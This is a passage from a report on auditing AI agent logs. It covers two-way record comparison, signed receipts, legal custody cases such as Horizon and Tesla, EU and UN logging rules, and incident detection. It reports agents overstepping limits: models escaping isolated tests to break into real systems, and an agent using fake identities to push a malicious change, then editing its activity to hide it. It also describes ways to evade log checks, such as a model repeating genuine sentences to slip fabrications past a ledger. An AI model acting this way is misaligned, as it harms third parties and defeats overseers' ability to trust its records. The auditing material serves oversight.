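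Asking more directly whether each of aider's logs was a faithful account didn't help much with missing entries. Claude called 7 of the 14 logs with a missing reply unfaithful, but also 5 of 13 faithful ones. DeepSeek flagged the faithful logs more often than those with an omission. Both did much better on the invented statement about tests, which Claude caught in all 14 logs and DeepSeek in 11. That statement was inconsistent with the rest of the log, which contained no output from the test run it described. A careful omission may leave no such inconsistency, so even a better reader would have no more evidence of it.

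### Comparing two records in both directions

With an independent record, an auditor can compare entries instead of judging whether the log seems honest. Suppose the accounting firm's mail gateway and its agent's log contain these entries for one morning:

| Email | Gateway's log | Agent's log | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| m-1 | Statement sent to the client | Statement sent to the client | The records agree |
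| m-2 | Accounts sent to an unknown address | No entry | The agent's log omitted an email |
| m-3 | No entry | Tax return sent to the client | The agent's log contains a fabricated email |
| m-4 | Invoice sent to an unknown address | Invoice sent to the client | The agent's log has the wrong recipient |

The auditor has to compare the records in both directions, because looking up each of the agent's entries in the gateway's log would reveal m-3 but not m-2, and starting from the gateway's entries would do the opposite.

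The explanations in the table are the most likely ones only if the gateway's log is complete and the agent is the account's only user. A staff member could have sent m-2 from the same account. The harness might have logged m-3 just before the connection failed, in which case the entry was premature but not invented. The auditor should check these possibilities before accusing anyone.

If the two logs have no shared identifier for each email, the auditor has to match emails by recipient, attachment hash and time, which might not distinguish two identical emails sent a minute apart. The gateway also needs to log details of each email, because the auditor couldn't detect the wrong recipient in m-4 from a count alone.

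Two records can also agree about an email without showing that its approval came first. An individual draft submitted to the IETF calls agreement between records "correspondence" and the approval coming first "precedence", and would require each record to indicate which of them it supports. Timestamps from two systems may not show the order if the systems' clocks differ by a few seconds. The firm could avoid this by having the gateway check for a valid approval before it delivers each email, and log the result.

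### How well the comparison worked

Dai and colleagues tested two-way comparison by keeping a ledger outside each harness. One part contained every message between the harness and the model, and another contained the programs that ran and the files that changed. A short program then compared the ledger with the harness's log, using one check for omissions and another for fabricated or changed entries.

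The rules needed exceptions because harnesses legitimately log some text that never passes to or from the model. For example, a harness often logs the output of a run's last tool call without sending it back to the model.

| Test | Alterations found | Clean logs wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| aider modified to write false logs | 28 of 28 | 0 of 28 |
| Claude runs, which the researchers used to develop the rules | 98 of 115 | Not measured |
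| DeepSeek runs, held back while developing the rules | 109 of 115 | 1 of 115 |
| GPT-5.5 runs, with all rules fixed beforehand | 64 of 66 | 0 of 84 |
| GPT-5.5 runs with the other two harnesses, added later | 52 of 56 | 0 of 56 |

The single false alarm in the DeepSeek runs understates the method's false alarm rate, because the researchers added some exceptions after reading those logs. With only the exceptions they had named in advance, they would have wrongly flagged 37 of the 115 clean logs. They therefore fixed every rule and exception before the GPT-5.5 runs, so the result from those runs, 64 out of 66 with no false alarms, is the strongest evidence for the method.

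The check for omissions flagged 15 of those 84 clean logs, but SWE-agent really had dropped tool calls from them. In the runs added later, it also flagged 6 logs from a harness called cline, which had shortened some long files. An auditor would have to investigate such differences even though nobody had tampered with the logs. The later figure of 52 out of 56 depends on a correction to the scoring, because the original script couldn't read one harness's database properly and would have given 47.

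A method that rarely raises false alarms might be too lenient. To check for this, the researchers compared 199 clean logs with ledgers from different tasks, and the rules flagged all 199.

They also gave a language model the rules and the ledger and asked it to add an undetectable fabrication to each of 100 logs. In 65 attempts it wrote something new, and the check caught every one. In the other 35 it repeated a genuine sentence from elsewhere in the log, and the check missed them all because the ledger contained those sentences. A stricter rule for repeated text caught all 50 attempts in the second round but also flagged 2 of 21 clean logs from cline.

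A harness can also give the model the same false information it writes in the log. The researchers built a harness that changed failing test results into passes before the model received them. The log and the ledger of messages then agreed on the false results. But the ledger of programs contained each test's exit code, a number that indicates whether a program succeeded. Checking these codes exposed the false results in all 11 runs where they occurred and raised no false alarms in 14 ordinary runs.

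If a harness altered the last tool output of a run, the change remained hard to detect because the ledger had only the exit code to compare the output with. The tests covered only short programming tasks under a single operator, so they don't show how well the method would work over weeks of office correspondence.

The researchers also gave the ledger to the language models that had read the logs. The models identified the software fault about as often as they had without it, and most of what they quoted from the ledger was still the agent's own words. The researchers didn't ask the models to look for alterations with the ledger available. For now, the better-tested approach is for a program to compare the records and a person to investigate the differences.

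### Where to keep an independent record

The right place for an independent record depends on the claim. Each possible writer records only part of what an agent does:

| Writer | What it can record | What it can't establish |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Text sent to the model and the model's replies, including requests to use tools | Whether the harness carried out a request, or did something the model never asked for |
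| Monitor on the agent's computer | Programs started, files changed and exit codes | What happened on other computers |
| Mail or network gateway | Messages that passed through it, with their recipients | Messages sent by another route, or whether a person approved them |
| Authorization server | Permissions granted, who approved them and when | Whether the agent used a permission |
| Affected service, such as a bank | Requests it received and what it did in response | Actions that didn't involve that service |

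To check that a person approved every external email, the accounting firm needs at least the logs from the gateway and the authorization server. The model provider's record would show the model's request to send an email, but a faulty harness could have sent the email twice or not at all. Zhao and colleagues recommend that official guidance include naming a second writer for every class of consequential action in each deployment and routinely comparing the records.

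The model provider's records are useful when the operator might be dishonest, because the operator can't change them. Dai and colleagues retrieved the provider's copies of all 708 model calls from their main GPT-5.5 runs, and each matched the ledger exactly. For the two harnesses added later, which receive replies piece by piece, the provider returned copies of only 426 of 584 calls. A firm that plans to rely on these copies should test whether it can retrieve them, and do so before the provider deletes them.

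Affected services are also well placed, because they receive the agent's requests directly. Figuera (2026), in *Notarized Agents*, proposes that they issue signed receipts:

1. The agent presents an access token that includes its owner's public encryption key.
2. The service handles the request and writes a receipt with the time, the result, and hashes of the input and output.
3. The service encrypts the receipt so that only the owner can read it, signs it, and submits it to a public append-only log.
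4. The owner later searches the log for receipts linked to that token, checks the signatures and decrypts them.

The agent and its operator don't have the service's signing key, so they can't forge a receipt. In Figuera's tests on a laptop, creating one took about 0.45 milliseconds, not counting the time to send it over the internet. Each receipt was 467 bytes. An owner could check 100,000 of them in about 32 seconds.

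The main obstacle is that services have little reason to take part, and Figuera puts adoption in 2026 at zero. The owner also needs to know whether any receipts are missing. If the public log contains twenty receipts and its operator returns only ten, those ten will still pass their checks. The owner can guard against this by downloading the whole log or by asking services to send receipts to several logs, but both take more work.

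The accounting firm can already check the agent's log without a receipt system, because its client's mailbox contains an independent record of the emails the client received. Comparing the two could reveal an email to that client that is fabricated in the log or missing from it, but not an email to a stranger.

### Routes around the record

A gateway can log only what passes through it. An email gateway, for example, would miss a client's accounts if an agent sent them through a web form or file upload. An agent that avoided every service that issues receipts would leave none, and its owner couldn't distinguish it from an agent that had done nothing.

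The operator therefore has to block the other routes. In the main GPT-5.5 runs, Dai and colleagues confined each harness so that it could connect to the outside only through the program that kept the ledger, and no connection bypassed that program. The accounting firm could set its firewall to let the agent's server reach only the mail gateway, the model provider and the file server. It should then test the restriction by trying to send a harmless file by every other route it can think of. The firewall wouldn't catch a file that the agent leaves in a shared folder for an employee to forward, so the firm would also need the file server's log.

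The firm also has to decide what happens when the recorder stops working. The product that Shaw tested can then either refuse a tool call or let it run and save a note that it ran without a decision. By default, it lets the call run. That may be reasonable for reading a calendar, but the firm should set it to refuse calls that send clients' files. Otherwise, someone could interrupt the recorder and then send the files.

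### Shared accounts and collusion

A gateway usually logs which account sent an email, not which person or program was using it. If staff and the agent share an account, it may be impossible to tell whether staff or the agent sent an extra email in the gateway's log, such as the fourth email in the March audit. The firm should give the agent its own account and keep the password from staff. The gateway should also log which program connected, in case the password leaks.

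Independence also depends on who is under suspicion. A gateway run by the firm's IT department is independent of the team that runs the agent, but not of the firm. An administrator with access to both systems could delete the same email from both logs, and comparing the logs would not reveal the deletion. A client worried about the firm's honesty needs a record kept outside the firm, such as the model provider's copies, or checkpoints of the gateway's log that the client holds.

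An outside service could collude with the operator too. Figuera suggests comparing records from several services, because a genuine action involving three services should produce three receipts. A false receipt from one would then look suspicious, but the comparison doesn't help when an action involves only one service.

### Cost and privacy

In Dai and colleagues' tests, passing messages through the recorder added little delay, a median of about 1.2 milliseconds per model call. The ledger needed at least 1.08 times as much storage as the harness's own log. In practice it used 2.78 times as much, mainly because some harnesses rewrote their whole log at every step and the researchers kept every version. Each log format also needed its own comparison rule of 15 to 26 lines of code, which someone has to maintain as the harness changes.

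Shaw's stricter design saves each decision before answering, which was more demanding. Writing the record took about 45% of the server's time per decision under light load, and one customer could make about 58 decisions a second before responses became too slow. An office with two thousand agent actions a day would be far below that limit, but a large company running thousands of agents might not be.

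Privacy may be a bigger concern for the accounting firm. A complete copy of the messages between its harness and the model would include the text of clients' letters and accounts, giving an intruder another place to steal them from. Zhao and colleagues advise keeping only the fields that the decision rule needs, and limiting who can read them and for how long. For the email claim, the gateway could keep the recipient, the time, the attachment's hash and a shared identifier, but not the message itself.

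Encryption protects a record's content, but anyone reading the public log in Figuera's system could still see which service signed each receipt and which receipts belonged to the same access token. If the agent used one token for all its work for a client, an outsider could learn how often it contacted that client's bank.

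## Keeping the records: custody, retention and law

A client may dispute one of the agent's emails years after the agent sent it. By then the mail gateway's log may be gone, or held by a company that won't release it. Before relying on a record, an overseer should ask who holds it, who can change it and who can obtain it. Much of this depends on contracts, court rules and regulations, and two well-known disputes show what happens when records are held under bad arrangements.

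### The Post Office Horizon scandal

The UK's Post Office began installing Horizon, an accounting system supplied by Fujitsu, in its branches in 1999. Subpostmasters, who ran most branches as independent businesses, had to cover the shortfalls that Horizon showed. Around 1,000 of them were wrongly prosecuted and convicted between 1999 and 2015, according to The Independent's *Post Office Horizon scandal may have caused at least 13 suicides*.

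In December 2019 the High Court ruled on how Horizon worked, in a case that 555 claimants, most of them subpostmasters, had brought against the Post Office. Mr Justice Fraser found that faults in the software could create false shortfalls and had done so. He also found that Fujitsu staff could insert, change or delete a branch's transactions remotely without the subpostmaster's knowledge, which the Post Office had denied for years. Some inserted transactions looked as though someone had entered them at the branch counter.

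Fujitsu kept a log of the staff with the most powerful access, but until July 2015 it showed only when they had logged on and off. An investigator could learn that an engineer had been in the system on a particular night, but not whether the engineer had changed a branch's accounts.

A court that knew about the remote access would have had good reason to ask how the prosecution knew that an entry came from the branch. The access doesn't prove that anyone altered the records in a particular prosecution, and software faults could cause a shortfall without remote access. The best evidence of an entry's origin was Fujitsu's archive of detailed transaction data. The Post Office had to request extracts from Fujitsu, and its contract covered only a limited number each year. A subpostmaster had to rely on the Post Office, which was often also the prosecutor, to ask for them.

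Parliament quashed convictions in bulk through an Act that became law on 24 May 2024 (Mayer Brown, 2025). A public inquiry under Sir Wyn Williams published the first volume of its final report, on the human impact and compensation, in July 2025. It concludes that Post Office bosses should have known the system was faulty but maintained that it was accurate. Williams found a "real possibility" that 13 people had taken their own lives as a result. He also wrote that later volumes would show "wholly unacceptable behaviour" by people at or associated with the Post Office and Fujitsu, according to TechMarketView's *Post Office and Fujitsu knew about Horizon's "bugs, errors and defects"* (2025).

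The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry had not published those volumes by November 2026, so its full findings on who knew about the faults and the remote access were still to come. It plans to publish the volumes together and was giving the people they criticise a chance to respond.

### Reforming the rules on computer evidence

English law once required proof that a computer had been working properly before a criminal court could rely on its output. A Law Commission recommendation led to the opposite rule, according to Computer Weekly. Courts now presume that a computer was operating correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary (Ministry of Justice, *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings*, 2025).

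The role of this presumption in the Horizon convictions is disputed, though people often blame it for them. Post Office Scandal's *Proposed amendment to legal presumption about the reliability of computers*, on a website about the affair, says its author knows of no subpostmaster's case in which anyone quoted the presumption. In a statement quoted by BCS, the UK's professional body for computing, the ministry blames deliberate failures to examine and disclose evidence. On this view, changing the presumption wouldn't have helped.

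The presumption affects who has to look for a fault log, although the ministry is right that changing it can't make a dishonest prosecutor hand one over. If the prosecution had been required to show that Horizon was reliable, it would have needed Fujitsu's records. Under the present rule, the defendant needs them to raise a doubt and may not know that they exist.

The ministry asked for evidence on reform in January 2025, and a year later peers were still asking what had resulted. JUSTICE's *Victims and Courts Bill* (2026) describes an amendment that would have set conditions for admitting computer evidence. In the March debate, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026), Baroness Kidron asked how someone harmed by a computer error could make their case without proper access to the system that produced the evidence. Lord Arbuthnot, who had met the minister,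 believed she would act through court rules instead of legislation, and complained that this would leave the presumption in place.

The main objection to a stricter rule, made by ministers in the previous government, is that almost all criminal cases involve some computer evidence, so shifting the burden of proof could cause long delays. Kidron replied that if such evidence is so common, the law can hardly leave it unexamined (the exchange is in Parallel Parliament's *All 1 Baroness Kidron contributions to the Victims and Courts Bill 2024-26*). A group of academics called Probable Futures has proposed a compromise, with three levels of scrutiny for different kinds of software. Complex probabilistic systems would face the most scrutiny and regulated devices that follow fixed rules the least, so a breathalyser reading would need less proof than an AI agent's account of what it did.

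The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee, which writes procedure for the criminal courts, has taken a smaller step. Its *1 May 2026 minutes* (2026) record that it approved draft rules for ministers to discuss with the peers. Members had worried about the "potentially severe consequences" of requiring proof in every case that a computer worked correctly. The draft would instead encourage compliance with existing statutory conditions, according to the committee's *1 May 2026 agenda* (2026). The draft belongs in Part 20 of the rules, which the committee's next set of changes, *The Criminal Procedure (Amendment) (No. 2) Rules 2026* (2026), did not amend.

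In its May 2026 *Report to the Standing Committee*, the US federal Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules recommended no action for now on proposed Rule 707, which concerns machine-generated evidence. The committee had revised the text and wanted to study it further.

An operator shouldn't rely on a presumption that its logs are reliable, because the presumption applies only until someone produces evidence of a fault. The operator will then need the change records, access logs and checkpoints that those defending Horizon lacked.

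### Benavides v. Tesla

In the Tesla case, the difficulty was getting the record at all. On 25 April 2019, a Tesla Model S using its Autopilot driver-assistance system drove through a T-junction in Key Largo, Florida, and hit a parked car, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injuring Dillon Angulo. The driver had been reaching for a dropped phone.

Within minutes of the crash, the car put together a file of video and other data from around that time, uploaded it to Tesla's servers and deleted its own copy. The file could help show what Autopilot had detected and how it had responded. Police and the victims' side asked for the crash data, but Tesla maintained that it didn't have the file.

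The Washington Post reported in August 2025 that the plaintiffs' experts obtained the car's Autopilot computer and brought in a hacker who specialises in Tesla's systems. The hacker recovered traces of the deleted file, which showed that the upload had reached Tesla. The company then found the data on its own servers. The plaintiffs accused Tesla of hiding the data. Tesla denied deliberately hiding it, but described its handling of the requests as clumsy.

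On 1 August 2025, a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33% responsible for the crash. The jury awarded $200 million in punitive damages and set Tesla's share of the compensation at about $43 million. Tesla said it would appeal. In February 2026 the trial judge, Beth Bloom, refused to overturn the verdict or order a new trial.

A hash chain would have made no difference here, because the file could be useless to the plaintiffs without being altered. Tesla, the defendant, held the only complete copy. The plaintiffs succeeded because the upload had left traces on a computer they could physically examine. A customer whose agent runs entirely on a supplier's servers may have no similar evidence to examine.

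The accounting firm can prepare for this when it signs a contract. If its mail supplier stores the gateway's log, the contract should give the firm the right to a copy in a readable format, and the firm should practise exporting one. It should also keep a receipt for every log file it sends away, recording the file's hash, the time and the recipient. If the supplier later says it never had the file, the receipt will be good evidence that it did.

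Others may also be unable to get the records they need. In July 2026 an autonomous agent broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and took about 17,600 actions over five days. In *Halo-record* (Zorz, 2026), Brian Kuan, who develops logging software, says the company reported that only some of the agent's logs could be retrieved.

### Logging duties in the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act includes logging duties for the systems it classes as high-risk. It mainly divides them between the *provider*, which develops a system or has it developed and puts it on the market under its own name, and the *deployer*, which uses it. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives the current text:

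| Article | Duty | Who has it |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Make the system technically able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime | Provider |
| 13(3)(f) | Where relevant, explain in the instructions how deployers can collect, store and interpret the logs | Provider |
| 19 | Keep the automatic logs under its control for at least six months | Provider |
| 21(2) | Give a competent authority access to those logs on a reasoned request | Provider |
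| 26(6) | Keep the automatic logs under its control for at least six months | Deployer |

Under Article 12, the log must be able to capture events relevant to three purposes: identifying risks or a substantial modification, supporting the provider's monitoring after sale, and letting the deployer monitor the system in use. A substantial modification is roughly an unplanned change that affects compliance with the Act's requirements, or one that alters the system's intended purpose. Many of the silent changes described earlier could qualify, so a log that never identifies the running version would be hard to reconcile with the article.

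Only remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, has a list of minimum fields. The log must record the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. For other systems, the provider must work out the fields from the purposes.

The six-month period is a minimum. Both articles require a period appropriate to the system's purpose, and other EU or national law, particularly on data protection, can set a different one. Banks and other financial institutions that are subject to governance rules under EU financial law must keep the logs with the records those rules require.

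The accounting firm's office agent probably isn't high-risk, because the Act's list of high-risk uses doesn't include sending statements to clients. The list does include ranking job applicants, so if the firm adapted the agent for that purpose, Article 25 would treat the firm as the provider, with all of a provider's duties.

The high-risk duties don't apply yet. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which came into force on 27 July 2026, postponed them. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) gives the new dates:

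- **2 December 2027** for the uses listed in Annex III, such as employment, education, law enforcement and critical infrastructure
- **2 August 2028** for AI in products covered by the EU safety laws in Annex I, such as medical devices

The Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* lists later dates for some public bodies. High-risk systems intended for public authorities have until August 2030 under a transitional rule, and components of certain large EU computer systems have until the end of that year.

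### What the articles leave open

None of these articles requires a log to be tamper-evident. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to resist attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to alter their use, outputs or performance. That could cover an outsider who breaks in and edits the log, but it doesn't clearly cover a deployer's own administrator, who is authorised to use the machine and may have the strongest motive to change an entry.

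The articles also do little to ensure that logs are complete. Article 12 covers what the system is able to record, and Articles 19 and 26(6) cover keeping the logs it generates. A provider could show that its harness logs every email in normal operation, and a deployer could show that it kept every log file for six months, yet the log might still lack an email from the minute the harness crashed. The articles don't require a second record that would reveal the gap.

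The words "under their control" could cause disputes too. Suppose a deployer uses an agent that runs on a hosting company's servers, and the company deletes its logs after 30 days. The deployer might argue that it never controlled the logs. An authority might answer that the deployer could have negotiated for copies. A written agreement about who keeps which log would avoid the argument.

The retention periods are also mismatched. A provider must keep technical documentation for ten years after the system goes on the market, and member states must arrange for authorities to have access to it if the provider goes bankrupt. The logs can be deleted after six months, and Article 19 has no bankruptcy provision. Three years after an incident, a regulator might have a detailed description of the system's intended behavior but no evidence of what happened.

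The two logging standards mentioned earlier could fill some of these gaps, but ISO/IEC 24970 was still a final draft in late August 2026, and prEN 18229-1, which also covers transparency and human oversight, was awaiting approval a month later. Once the European Commission lists a European standard in the EU's Official Journal, a provider that follows it is legally presumed to meet the requirements it covers, but following a draft gives no such presumption. Until a standard is final, a buyer that wants hash chains, outside checkpoints or a second record should put them in the contract.

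### Recorders for automated driving

Cars mostly fall outside these articles, because the AI Act leaves vehicle safety to separate legislation. UN Regulation No. 157 has more specific logging rules for systems that keep a car in its lane and control its speed without constant attention from the driver. It would not have applied to Autopilot in the Key Largo crash, because Autopilot was a driver-assistance system that required the driver's attention.

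A car with such a system needs a Data Storage System for Automated Driving, a recorder designed to show whether the driver or the system was in control. The regulation lists the events to record, including:

- the system switching on or off
- a request for the driver to take over
- the start and end of an emergency manoeuvre
- a detected collision
- a severe failure of the system or the vehicle

Each entry must record the type of event, the date and time and, where appropriate, the reason. The software version in the car at the time must also be identifiable, which ties the log to the approved system, as the accounting firm wants for its agent.

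The manufacturer builds the recorder and the car writes the entries, so the record isn't independent. The regulation partly compensates by specifying the contents in advance and having an approval authority check the design. The data must be protected against manipulation, such as erasure, survive a crash of specified severity, and be readable through a standard connection in the car. National law determines who may read the data, but a person with that right shouldn't have to depend on the manufacturer's servers.

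A manufacturer can't get approval to sell a model whose recorder fails these requirements, and an authority can withdraw approval if the cars produced don't match the approved design. The sanction therefore applies to the design. A single missing entry after a crash is evidence of a possible breach, and investigators would have to find out whether a defect, damage or tampering caused it.

The recorder is designed to store only a narrow range of data. It could show that the system issued a takeover request four seconds before a collision, but not what the cameras detected. A separate event data recorder, covered by UN Regulation No. 160, stores values such as speed and braking from the seconds around a crash. Neither recorder is meant to hold the kind of video that Tesla had on its servers.

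The automated-driving recorder also overwrites its oldest entries once it is full. A note to the regulation suggests room for 2,500 timestamps, or about six months of use, so if an owner hears of a defect a year later, the relevant entries may be gone.

### Audit trails for medicines

Drug manufacturers have worked under rules for electronic audit trails since 1997, when the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) adopted 21 CFR Part 11, its rules on electronic records. They require a secure, computer-generated and time-stamped audit trail of every operator action that creates, modifies or deletes an electronic record. A change must not obscure what was there before. The company must keep the trail for at least as long as the record itself, and FDA inspectors can read and copy it.

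Suppose a chemist tests a batch of tablets and gets a failing result of 88%, then reprocesses the data and gets 96%, which passes. The computer should keep both values, with the chemist's name, the times and the change between them. The second value may be correct, because the first could have come from a faulty setting. But the company still has to investigate and explain the failure, and can't report only the better number.

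The FDA's 2018 guidance, *Data Integrity and Compliance With Drug CGMP*, advises against sharing login accounts. (CGMP stands for current good manufacturing practice, the FDA's rules for making medicines.) The guidance also recommends that a system's administrators be independent of the people responsible for the content of its records. Without that separation, a laboratory manager who could switch off the audit trail or change the clock would be in a similar position to Fujitsu's engineers.

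Under the guidance, staff who review a production or test record should also review its audit trail. For important data, they should do so before the company releases the batch. A company can therefore break the rules by not reviewing a trail, even if the trail is fully preserved. The AI Act also requires deployers to monitor high-risk systems, but this duty is vaguer and depends on the provider's instructions.

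Under US law, a drug counts as "adulterated" if its maker didn't follow good manufacturing practice, even if the drug itself is fine. Unreliable records can be enough to show that it didn't. The FDA can issue a public warning letter, block imports or go to court. In 2003 it announced that it would not normally enforce some of Part 11's requirements on audit trails, validation and retention, but would continue to enforce the older record-keeping rules for manufacturing, which carry most of the legal force.

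| | AI Act, high-risk systems | UN automated-driving recorder | US medicines rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the record? | The AI system | The car | The manufacturer's computer system, automatically |
| Who reads it? | Provider and deployer, and authorities on request | Whoever national law permits | The company's reviewers and FDA inspectors |
| How long does it last? | At least six months, with exceptions | Until new entries overwrite it | As long as the underlying record, usually at least a year after the batch expires |
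| Does the rule cover tampering? | Not in the logging articles | Yes, it requires adequate protection | Yes, earlier values must stay visible |
| What is a breach? | A system that can't log the relevant events, or logs deleted too early or withheld from an authority | A recorder that omits a required event, or whose data are unprotected or unreadable | Deleted or hidden results, a disabled trail, shared accounts, or a trail nobody reviews |

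This kind of audit trail can't reveal a test the chemist ran on a machine outside the system. To detect one, inspectors need other evidence, such as the instrument's own history or how much of the sample was used, much as the accounting firm needs its gateway.

### How long to keep the records

Disputes can start long after the retention periods in these rules have ended. Before Horizon, some Post Office branches used a program called Capture, which ran from floppy disks. Lord Beamish told the House of Lords that the Post Office had no information about Capture when he first raised it. Campaigners and former users had to piece together how it worked. By March 2026 the first Capture conviction was on its way to the Court of Appeal, and the person convicted had died.

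Keeping everything forever is also risky, because the agent's log contains clients' names, correspondence and finances, and a thief could steal more of this with each extra year of records. EU data-protection law also bars organisations from keeping personal data in identifiable form for longer than their purpose requires, so the accounting firm has to justify how long it keeps each type of data.

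A firm can decide how long to keep its records by starting from the claims they have to settle. In England, for instance, a client usually has six years to sue for breach of contract. The firm might reasonably keep evidence that it approved and sent each email for six years, but delete the agent's working notes after a few months. If the firm kept logs for only six months, the record of an email the agent sent on 14 October 2026 would be gone by the time a client complained about it in May 2027.

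The firm should suspend deletion of the relevant records as soon as it expects a dispute. It should also log each deletion, with the rule that allowed it and the range of entries affected, so that an auditor can tell a scheduled deletion from a suspicious gap.

### Separating content from hashes

Deleting part of a hash-chained log creates a technical problem, because the later links depend on the deleted entries. The firm can avoid it by keeping the content elsewhere and putting only its hash in the log:

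```json
{
  "time": "2026-10-14T09:31:07Z",
  "run": "r-0412",
  "step": 17,
  "tool": "send_email",
  "content_ref": "c-88120",
  "content_sha256": "5b1e...d0",
  "delete_content_after": "2032-10-14"
}
```

When the firm deletes the content of item c-88120, the chain still verifies because the hash stays in place. An auditor can confirm that the agent sent an email at 09:31, but can no longer see who it was sent to or check whether it complied with rules about recipients. The firm should therefore delete the content only after the last date on which it might have to prove compliance.

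A hash can also reveal more than it seems to. Suppose the log has a separate hash of each recipient's address. Someone with a list of the firm's 400 clients could hash all 400 addresses in a fraction of a second and look for matches. The usual remedy is to add a long random value, called a salt, before hashing:

`stored hash = H(salt || address)`

The firm keeps the salt with the content and deletes both together. Without the salt, an outsider can't test a guess about the content against the hash. The firm can also give the client the salt when it sends the email. The client could then prove years later that its copy of the email matches the log, even if the firm has deleted everything but the hash.

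Redaction is a simpler but less reliable method. Kuan's halo-record, an open-source logging program, stores hashes of a tool's arguments with a redacted summary, according to Zorz. It finds sensitive text by matching common patterns for passwords and personal data, so it can miss text with no recognisable pattern, such as a sentence about a client's divorce.

### Showing an auditor only some of the events

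An auditor can check a log at two levels if each event's content has its own encryption key, as in the system that Bindschaedler and colleagues built. Without any keys, the auditor can check that an event's record is in the log and matches the outside checkpoint. If the operator then discloses the key for that event, the auditor can decrypt the content, hash it and compare the result with the hash in the record. The operator can't substitute altered content, because its hash would be different.

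The part of each record that stays readable includes the tool's name and the time, which helps an auditor choose which events to open, for example every use of the mail tool on one afternoon. The auditor should choose because an operator could open only the harmless events. But the readable part also reveals some information about the client, such as a burst of activity just before a tax deadline.

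A court order for a batch key would open every event in the batch, so the researchers promise selective disclosure only when the operator and auditor cooperate. They suggest that future versions could use zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic method that could show that an event complied with a policy without revealing its content.

The same design makes it harder to delete a single event. Some systems "delete" encrypted data by destroying the key, which is convenient when copies exist in many backups. That wouldn't work here, because anyone with the batch key, or the master secret behind all the batch keys, could recompute the event's key. The firm would have to delete every copy of the encrypted content, or use an unrelated random key for each event and store thousands of keys safely.

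Someone also has to keep the encrypted content available. Bindschaedler and colleagues leave the operator to agree with its clients or regulator where to store it and when to disclose it. If the accounting firm held the only copy and the only keys, its client could be in a similar position to the plaintiffs in the Tesla case. The accounting firm could instead give an encrypted copy and the keys to an escrow agent, such as a law firm, with written conditions for releasing individual events.

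## Reading the records and reaching a verdict

An escrow agent's copy of the log protects the accounting firm's client only if somebody reads it. In 2025, a set of public logs turned out to have contained evidence of a serious security error for a year and a half before the affected company acted on it.

### The 1.1.1.1 certificates

Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, runs a free service at 1.1.1.1 that looks up websites' numerical addresses for millions of devices. Between February 2024 and August 2025, Fina CA, a Croatian certificate authority, issued twelve certificates for that address without Cloudflare's permission. An attacker who had one of them and its private key, and who could intercept traffic, could have impersonated the service to any device that trusted Fina. Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025) quotes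 Fina's explanation that someone had entered the addresses incorrectly during internal tests.

Fina submitted the certificates to the public Certificate Transparency logs, where site owners can look for certificates they didn't request. Cloudflare operates some of these logs and alerts its own customers to suspicious certificates, but it missed these. Fina revoked some of the twelve within minutes and others after weeks. Three were still valid on 3 September 2025, when *Incident Report* (Zhang, 2025) drew attention to them on a public mailing list.

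Someone posted about the problem on a technology forum on 1 September. Cloudflare received two reports through its official channel over the next two days, and its staff misjudged both. A message to a public mailing list on 3 September reached the right team, which replied 34 minutes later. The team declared an incident at 12:08 and had a list of nine of the certificates by 12:23.

Cloudflare gives three reasons why its monitoring failed. Its system didn't raise alerts for certificates issued to IP addresses. It also didn't filter its alerts enough, so staff couldn't keep up with them by hand. And because there were so many alerts, the company hadn't turned them on for all of its own domains.

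Cloudflare promised to fix all three problems and to change how it handled outside reports. Fina revoked the remaining certificates on 4 September, and Microsoft, whose software trusted Fina by default, blocked them. Cloudflare found no evidence that anyone had misused them. It also called the detection lucky because, unlike browsers, most software that uses such look-up services accepts certificates that aren't in any public log.

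The accounting firm can look for similar faults by testing its alarms. It could send a harmless email from the agent's account to an unapproved address and time how long a person takes to respond. It should also have someone report a fake problem through the address clients would use, since a warning from outside may arrive before any alarm.

### Two investigations in July 2026

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped an isolated test and got into Hugging Face's systems. Anthropic then searched its own cybersecurity tests for anything similar. In these tests, a model has to break into a simulated network and retrieve secret information. According to the prompts, Claude had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left some machines connected.

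Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 runs that found six in which Claude had broken into real systems, belonging to three organisations. The review began on 23 July and identified all three incidents by the next day, although the earliest dated from April. The two organisations Anthropic reached hadn't noticed the intrusions, so no complaint had prompted anyone to look. Anthropic accepted that it and the partner that built the tests could have more thoroughly reviewed the network logs or the transcripts, which record each run, including the text the model wrote and the results of its tool calls.

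The search also missed an intrusion from January, because the AI agent Anthropic relied on overlooked a whole set of tests that also had internet access. Staff discovered the set in August while gathering transcripts for METR, an independent organisation that was to investigate the incidents. Reading the first 141,006 transcripts more carefully wouldn't have helped, because the missing incident wasn't among them. An auditor should ask how the operator compiled the list of runs and check it against another source, such as the model provider's bills.

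The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, found its own incident through a different record. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, its security monitoring detected data leaving a test machine on 28 July through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. The team running the test started reviewing the agent's activity within minutes. The agent, which used Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, had proposed a malicious change to a real open-source project and created fake identities to press a maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. AISI stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert.

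AISI then examined all 122 runs of the test, using automated scanning and expert reading, and found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of them. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access, so the connection alone did not indicate a problem.

The investigators needed more than one record. Network monitoring could show that data had left through Tor, but they had to read the transcript to learn what the agent was doing. The project's public page could have misled them, because after someone challenged the agent, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. One agent also left messages and accounts on GitHub that later agents found and used, so a reader who judged each run separately could have missed the connection.

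AISI acknowledged that it had detected the traffic afterwards, through general security monitoring. The agents had been taking such actions since 25 July. Monitoring designed for the test could have flagged or blocked those actions sooner.

### Searching with rules, models and people

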